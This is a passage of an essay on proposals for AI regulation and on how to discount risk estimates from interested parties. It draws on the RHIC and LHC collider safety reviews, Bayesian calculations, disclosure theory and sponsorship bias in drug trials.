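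In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Their main complaints were that Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to be licensed, would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

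The objection about licences is strongest if the company chooses its evaluator. Suppose each of five competent evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others. A company that picks one at random gets a clean report 30% of the time. If it can find out their views informally and then hire the most favourable, the chance of a clean report rises to 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, without anybody lying. A licence alone would not prevent this, since all five might hold one. Having the regulator assign the evaluator would help more. Another argument against licensing while the field is so small is that a licensing office that was slow or friendly to the companies could shut out critics such as METR, which needed no licence to publish its objections to Anthropic's reports.

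The court test matters even more than the licence because, when nobody can measure the probability, the result depends mostly on who has to prove what. If informed estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a government that has to prove the danger imminent will lose, but so would a company that had to prove the chance was below one in a million. American reactor owners had to satisfy the regulator before they could operate, whereas Anthropic's draft would have put the burden on the government. The case for the draft is that officials can misuse a power to stop models, and Anthropic had seen in the 18-day suspension in June what harm unexplained discretion could do.

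Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape for their own benefit. A revenue threshold like California's would remove much of the burden on small rivals. Anthropic would still gain an advantage over other large companies if the required assessments resembled the ones it already writes.

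OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders with access to the model could measure its perplexity, which they could not do with a probability of catastrophe. But perplexity measures ability, so someone would still have to judge how dangerous a given score was and whether the safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also objected that companies could easily game it.

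Others wanted governments to act together. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. An international agreement would need inspectors whom rival governments all trusted. Appointing them would probably be hard, since there were quarrels even over who should sit on the UN panel, which cannot inspect or forbid anything.

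## How far to discount an interested party's estimate

A discount is the adjustment a reader makes to an estimate because of who produced it and how. Particle colliders are a good case for studying discounts because laboratories have had to judge whether their own experiments could destroy the Earth, and nearly everyone able to check their answer works in the same field.

### Colliders and the end of the world

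In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had written the 1957 reactor study, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he raised another danger, as the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The collisions might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, perhaps until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres in radius. Wilczek thought this implausible. The laboratory's director asked him and three other physicists for a report.

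The revised version of Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small pieces of it must last long enough to matter, their charge must be negative, and the collider must be able to make them. The four physicists rested their case on theoretical reasons to doubt each condition. They also cited the Moon, which has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei from space and iron on its surface over five billion years. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in ten years.

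The Moon argument has a gap. A strangelet made there would be moving fast and might break up before it could settle, while a collider's head-on collisions could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them in something like a supernova. The three physicists calculated from the observed number of supernovae that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. Jaffe and his colleagues acknowledged in their revision that other critics had then found a gap in this argument too. It fails if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but not the millions of years that a star takes to form. Both teams concluded that RHIC was safe,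 although neither piece of astronomical evidence was conclusive.

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) whether these upper limits on the risk from RHIC would be acceptable if the true risk were as high as they allowed. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Dar's limit over ten years is one in 50 million, which is 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion, and nobody would have approved a machine that was certain to kill 120 people. The weakest lunar limit in the first version of the Brookhaven report was one in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, yet the report said that it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and his colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their own limit the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

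Jaffe and colleagues dropped the word "comfortable" from their Brookhaven report, tightened their calculation tenfold and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had presented the resulting 120 deaths as a forecast, but Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. Kent was arguing that the limit could not reassure anybody by itself, and Dar's team had relied on it alone for reassurance. Jaffe and colleagues had a better reply, that the assumptions needed to defeat the astronomical evidence "bend, if not break, the laws of physics".

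Kent's own standard is also open to dispute. He argued from British limits on the danger from nuclear waste that the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth was far below one in 10^15 a year. He conceded that a full cost-benefit analysis might allow a higher risk, and that some people found such a standard impossibly Utopian.

The judge Richard Posner objected to the panel because each member either planned to work on RHIC or wanted its results. Kapusta (2008) replied in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* that, as far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together, and that physicists enjoy challenging one another. This is a good answer to a charge of collusion, but Posner's objection was to the members' interest in running RHIC, which all four could have without ever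 having worked together.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had the same problem with its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety argument changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams calculated that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 a CERN group answered that such black holes would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody had observed. The next year a leading theorist questioned that prediction, and CERN commissioned more work.

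In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) considered what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate. In some scenarios, they would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun died. In the others, they would grow quickly, but cosmic rays would long ago have made the same kind of black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars, and astronomers would not see so many old ones.

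CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), drew on this work. Johnson writes that CERN had stopped relying on Hawking radiation. Ellis and colleagues no longer needed it, but they still gave it as a reason. Johnson also places all five reviewers at CERN, while their byline lists one at an institute in Moscow. Mangano was one of the other four, so he was reviewing his own paper.

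The wording was stronger the further it was from the calculation. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The review found "no conceivable danger", and CERN's scientific policy committee called that "proof". In 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero rather than very small.

In 2010 John Ellis, the review's first author, called such safety reviews "a foregone conclusion". He may have meant only that the cosmic-ray argument was so strong that nobody expected a surprise. A conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it keep changing is a warning sign, but the 2008 argument was better than the one it replaced, because it held even if the earlier one failed.

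### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues gave a formula that allows for a flaw in the argument behind a calculated probability. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound, and read P(X|A) as the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The authors of a safety report estimate only P(X|A). Suppose they put it at one in a billion, that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The total is

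10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the authors could refine their calculation to one in a trillion and the total would hardly move.

| Claimed probability | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
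| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

One flaw in 1,000 is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Dar's argument has about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Kent argues in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that a one in a million chance of error is negligible in everyday research but alarming when the argument is supposed to rule out the end of the world.

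In August 1999, NASA's Cassini probe, carrying 33 kilograms of plutonium, flew close past the Earth on its way to Saturn. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, NASA had estimated a three-in-a-trillion chance that a software error would cause an accident during the fly-by. Cassini passed safely, but weeks later NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

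Corrections can also be wrong. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) noted that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, since nobody is left to make observations on a planet that has been destroyed. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on a safety case that overlooked this. Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement limit of one in a trillion a year, but Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their derivation contained a fundamental error. Kent's own 2003 paper misstated the weakest Brookhaven limit as one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, which he corrected in 2015 after a query from Johnson.

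The hardest number to choose is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. For illustration, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that its safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. Jaffe and colleagues had already sketched such an argument for RHIC, which was that a flaw in the evidence from the Moon would not make strangelets any easier to produce. A reader who finds this convincing might use one in a million, as in the fourth row of the table, which makes the total only double the claimed probability.

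But that confidence comes from theory, which might also be wrong. A second argument, like a second reactor safeguard, helps only if it can still hold when the first fails.

The formula matters much less for high estimates, as the last row shows. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The formula still applies if an AI company calls the risk "very low" and means one in 10,000 or less.

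### What the same words are worth from different people

Incentives call for a different calculation. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from some technology is high. Its producer then reports that the risk is "very low", as it would 95% of the time if the risk really were low. How much the report should reassure the reader depends on how often the producer would say the same thing if the risk were high. If the answer is 10% of the time, the chance that the risk is high falls to

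(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

If the producer would say "very low" 70% of the time when the risk was high, hearing it should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 7.6%. If the producer would say so 95% of the time, as often as when the risk was low, the estimate should stay at 10%.

The same applies to alarming reports. Each case in the table starts from 10%. The second and third rows describe a producer that loses money by raising an alarm, and the last two describe a different producer that gains by raising one.

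| Report | How often if the risk is high | How often if the risk is low | Chance that the risk is high, after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very low", from a producer with little at stake | 10% | 95% | 1% |
| "Very low", from a producer that alarm would cost | 70% | 95% | 8% |
| Alarm, from the same producer | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Alarm, from a producer that alarm would pay | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| "Very low", from the same producer | 5% | 40% | 1% |

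A report that goes against its producer's interest is therefore much stronger evidence than one that serves it. The high core melt figure in the Rasmussen study belongs in the third row. Anthropic's decision to raise its grade to "low" also belongs there, but more weakly, because candour can also win a company trust. Kent is another mild case, since he thanked CERN for financial support in the paper that criticised CERN's physicists. An anti-nuclear group that declared a reactor safe would belong in the last row.

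Repeated reports from the same party add less information than independent reports would. If the bias of the producer in the second row is the same every time and there is no new evidence, its fifth "very low" report only repeats the first, and the chance stays near 8%. A reader who treated the five reports as independent would instead bring the chance down to 2.4%.

The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the 10% or the 70%. A reader can estimate them from a producer's record on past questions whose answers are now known, but such a record seldom exists for catastrophes. The calculation is still useful because it shows what to argue about. A producer's sincerity matters less, since a sincere person who wants the machine to run may also say "very low" 70% of the time.

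### When silence is bad news

A producer may also say nothing. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, explain why a sceptical reader should often assume the worst when it does.

Suppose five companies have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each knows its own risk and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, readers will assume each has the average risk, 3, so the companies at 1 and 2 gain by publishing. The average among the silent companies is then 4, so the company at 3 publishes. That raises the average to 4.5, so the company at 4 publishes too. The company at 5 has nothing to gain by publishing, but readers can infer its risk from its silence.

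Critics knew that the Atomic Energy Commission had an unpublished update from 1964–65, and they correctly inferred that it was unwelcome. The same inference works in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the trials registered with the US drug regulator against the published ones. Of 74 trials, the companies had left 23 unpublished, and the regulator had judged 22 of those negative or questionable.

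Treating silence as a sign of a bad result fails when the reader cannot tell whether the producer has a result to hide. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A company might publish a good result and hide a bad one, but it might also never have done the study. If there was a 50% chance that it had, its silence raises the chance of a high risk only to 18%. If there was a 99% chance, its silence raises it to 92%. Readers would therefore learn a good deal from a law requiring companies to say which assessments they have carried out, even if the results stayed secret.

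Silence is also weaker evidence of bad results when a company has other reasons not to publish. Details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and training methods can help competitors, so a safe company might withhold both. The theory also assumes that readers can verify whatever a company discloses. They can verify a test log, but not a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so a company with a bad estimate could safely publish an invented one instead of staying silent. Finally, the theory assumes that readers notice when information is missing. If most don't, a company with bad results loses little by withholding them.

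### How large the bias is in drug trials

Medicine has the best measurements of how a sponsor's interest affects results, because thousands of trials address similar questions with and without company money. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review by the international medical-evidence network Cochrane, pooled comparisons from 75 papers. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. By the first ratio, if half of independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored trials would.

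By the usual standards, the sponsored trials were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and better at concealing who was getting which treatment. The bias must therefore come largely from elsewhere, such as a weak rival drug or dose, or the company's choice of what to publish. Conclusions also matched results less often in the sponsored trials, so the data are a better guide than the stated conclusions. The clearest illustration is *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006), which found that the sponsor's own product came out ahead in 90% of company-sponsored comparisons of these and similar drugs.

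Multiplying an AI company's risk estimate by 1.27 would be a mistake, because that ratio measures how often results are favourable, not how far they are from the truth. Part of it may not be bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. On harms, the question closest to catastrophe, the Cochrane reviewers could not tell whether sponsorship mattered, because their range for the ratio was 0.64 to 2.93.

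The drug figures are probably too small for catastrophe estimates. A trial has a control group, a plan fixed in advance, and patients who recover or don't, all of which limit how much a sponsor can influence the result. Nothing comparable limited General Electric in the dispute over failed reactor shutdowns, and its figure was hundreds of billions of times lower than the regulator's. The drug trials do show that interest can shift the results of careful work by competent people without fraud, but they don't measure how large the shift is when there is little data.

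### Whether judging the source is a fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A physicist who wants RHIC to run may still be right about strangelets, and pointing to the physicist's career does not show that the physics is wrong.

Discounting an argument because of who made it is a fallacy when readers can check the argument themselves. Anyone can multiply one in 50 million by six billion, so it does not matter who did it first. But most readers cannot check whether iron nuclei are a fair substitute for gold ones in a calculation about the Moon, so they have to rely on an expert's word. That word is evidence only to the extent that the expert would have said something else if the facts were different. For the same reason, courts consider whether a witness stands to gain from the testimony.

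Johnson argues that the discount should grow with the number of judgement calls that outsiders can't check. No bias could make a scientist believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long chain of reasoning leaves many places where wishful thinking can affect a judgement. He also suggests that courts compare what experts say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. If a physicist treats Hawking radiation as certain in a safety report but as an open question in a grant application, the inconsistency is useful evidence for the court.

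The objection is reasonable when the discounting is careless. A reader who corrects an error and then discounts the estimate again for its author's motives counts the same fault twice. Almost everybody has some interest, so a reader who looks hard enough can find a reason to dismiss any unwelcome number. Judging an estimate by its source can also mislead, as it would have with the earthquake forecasts for American reactors, where the regulator's contractor later moved towards the industry's lower figures. A fair test is whether the reader would apply the same discount to the estimate of an ally with as much at stake.

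### Moving the estimate or widening its band

A reader who distrusts an estimate can adjust it against the producer's interest or keep it and widen the error band. Widening the band doesn't require assuming bias, and it suits cases where the direction of the error is unclear. The Lewis panel, for example, could not tell whether the Rasmussen study's core melt figure was too high or too low.

For small probabilities, the effects of the two methods are more similar than one might expect. The table starts from a producer's estimate of one in a million and again uses a log-normal curve, with the band covering the middle 90%.

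| Treatment | Median | Band | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's estimate, factor of 10 either way | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 375,000 |
| Moved up tenfold | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 37,500 |
| Band widened to a factor of 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 20,000 |

The wider band raises the mean more than the tenfold discount does, although it leaves the median unchanged and also allows for a much smaller risk. Ord and colleagues argued that an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, in reply to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. Anyone calculating expected deaths can therefore widen the band without considering the producer's motives. But a reader who looks only at the median, or at a grade such as "very low", will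 see no change, so for that reader the estimate itself has to be raised.

When an estimate is high, doubt is instead a reason to lower it. Suppose someone who gains from alarm puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. A reader would otherwise have said 5%, and gives the speaker's reasoning an even chance of being sound. That reader should arrive at 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15%, which is well below the speaker's figure but still three times the reader's own. To stay at 5%, the reader would have to be certain that the reasoning was worthless, and the speaker's motive alone does not justify that certainty.
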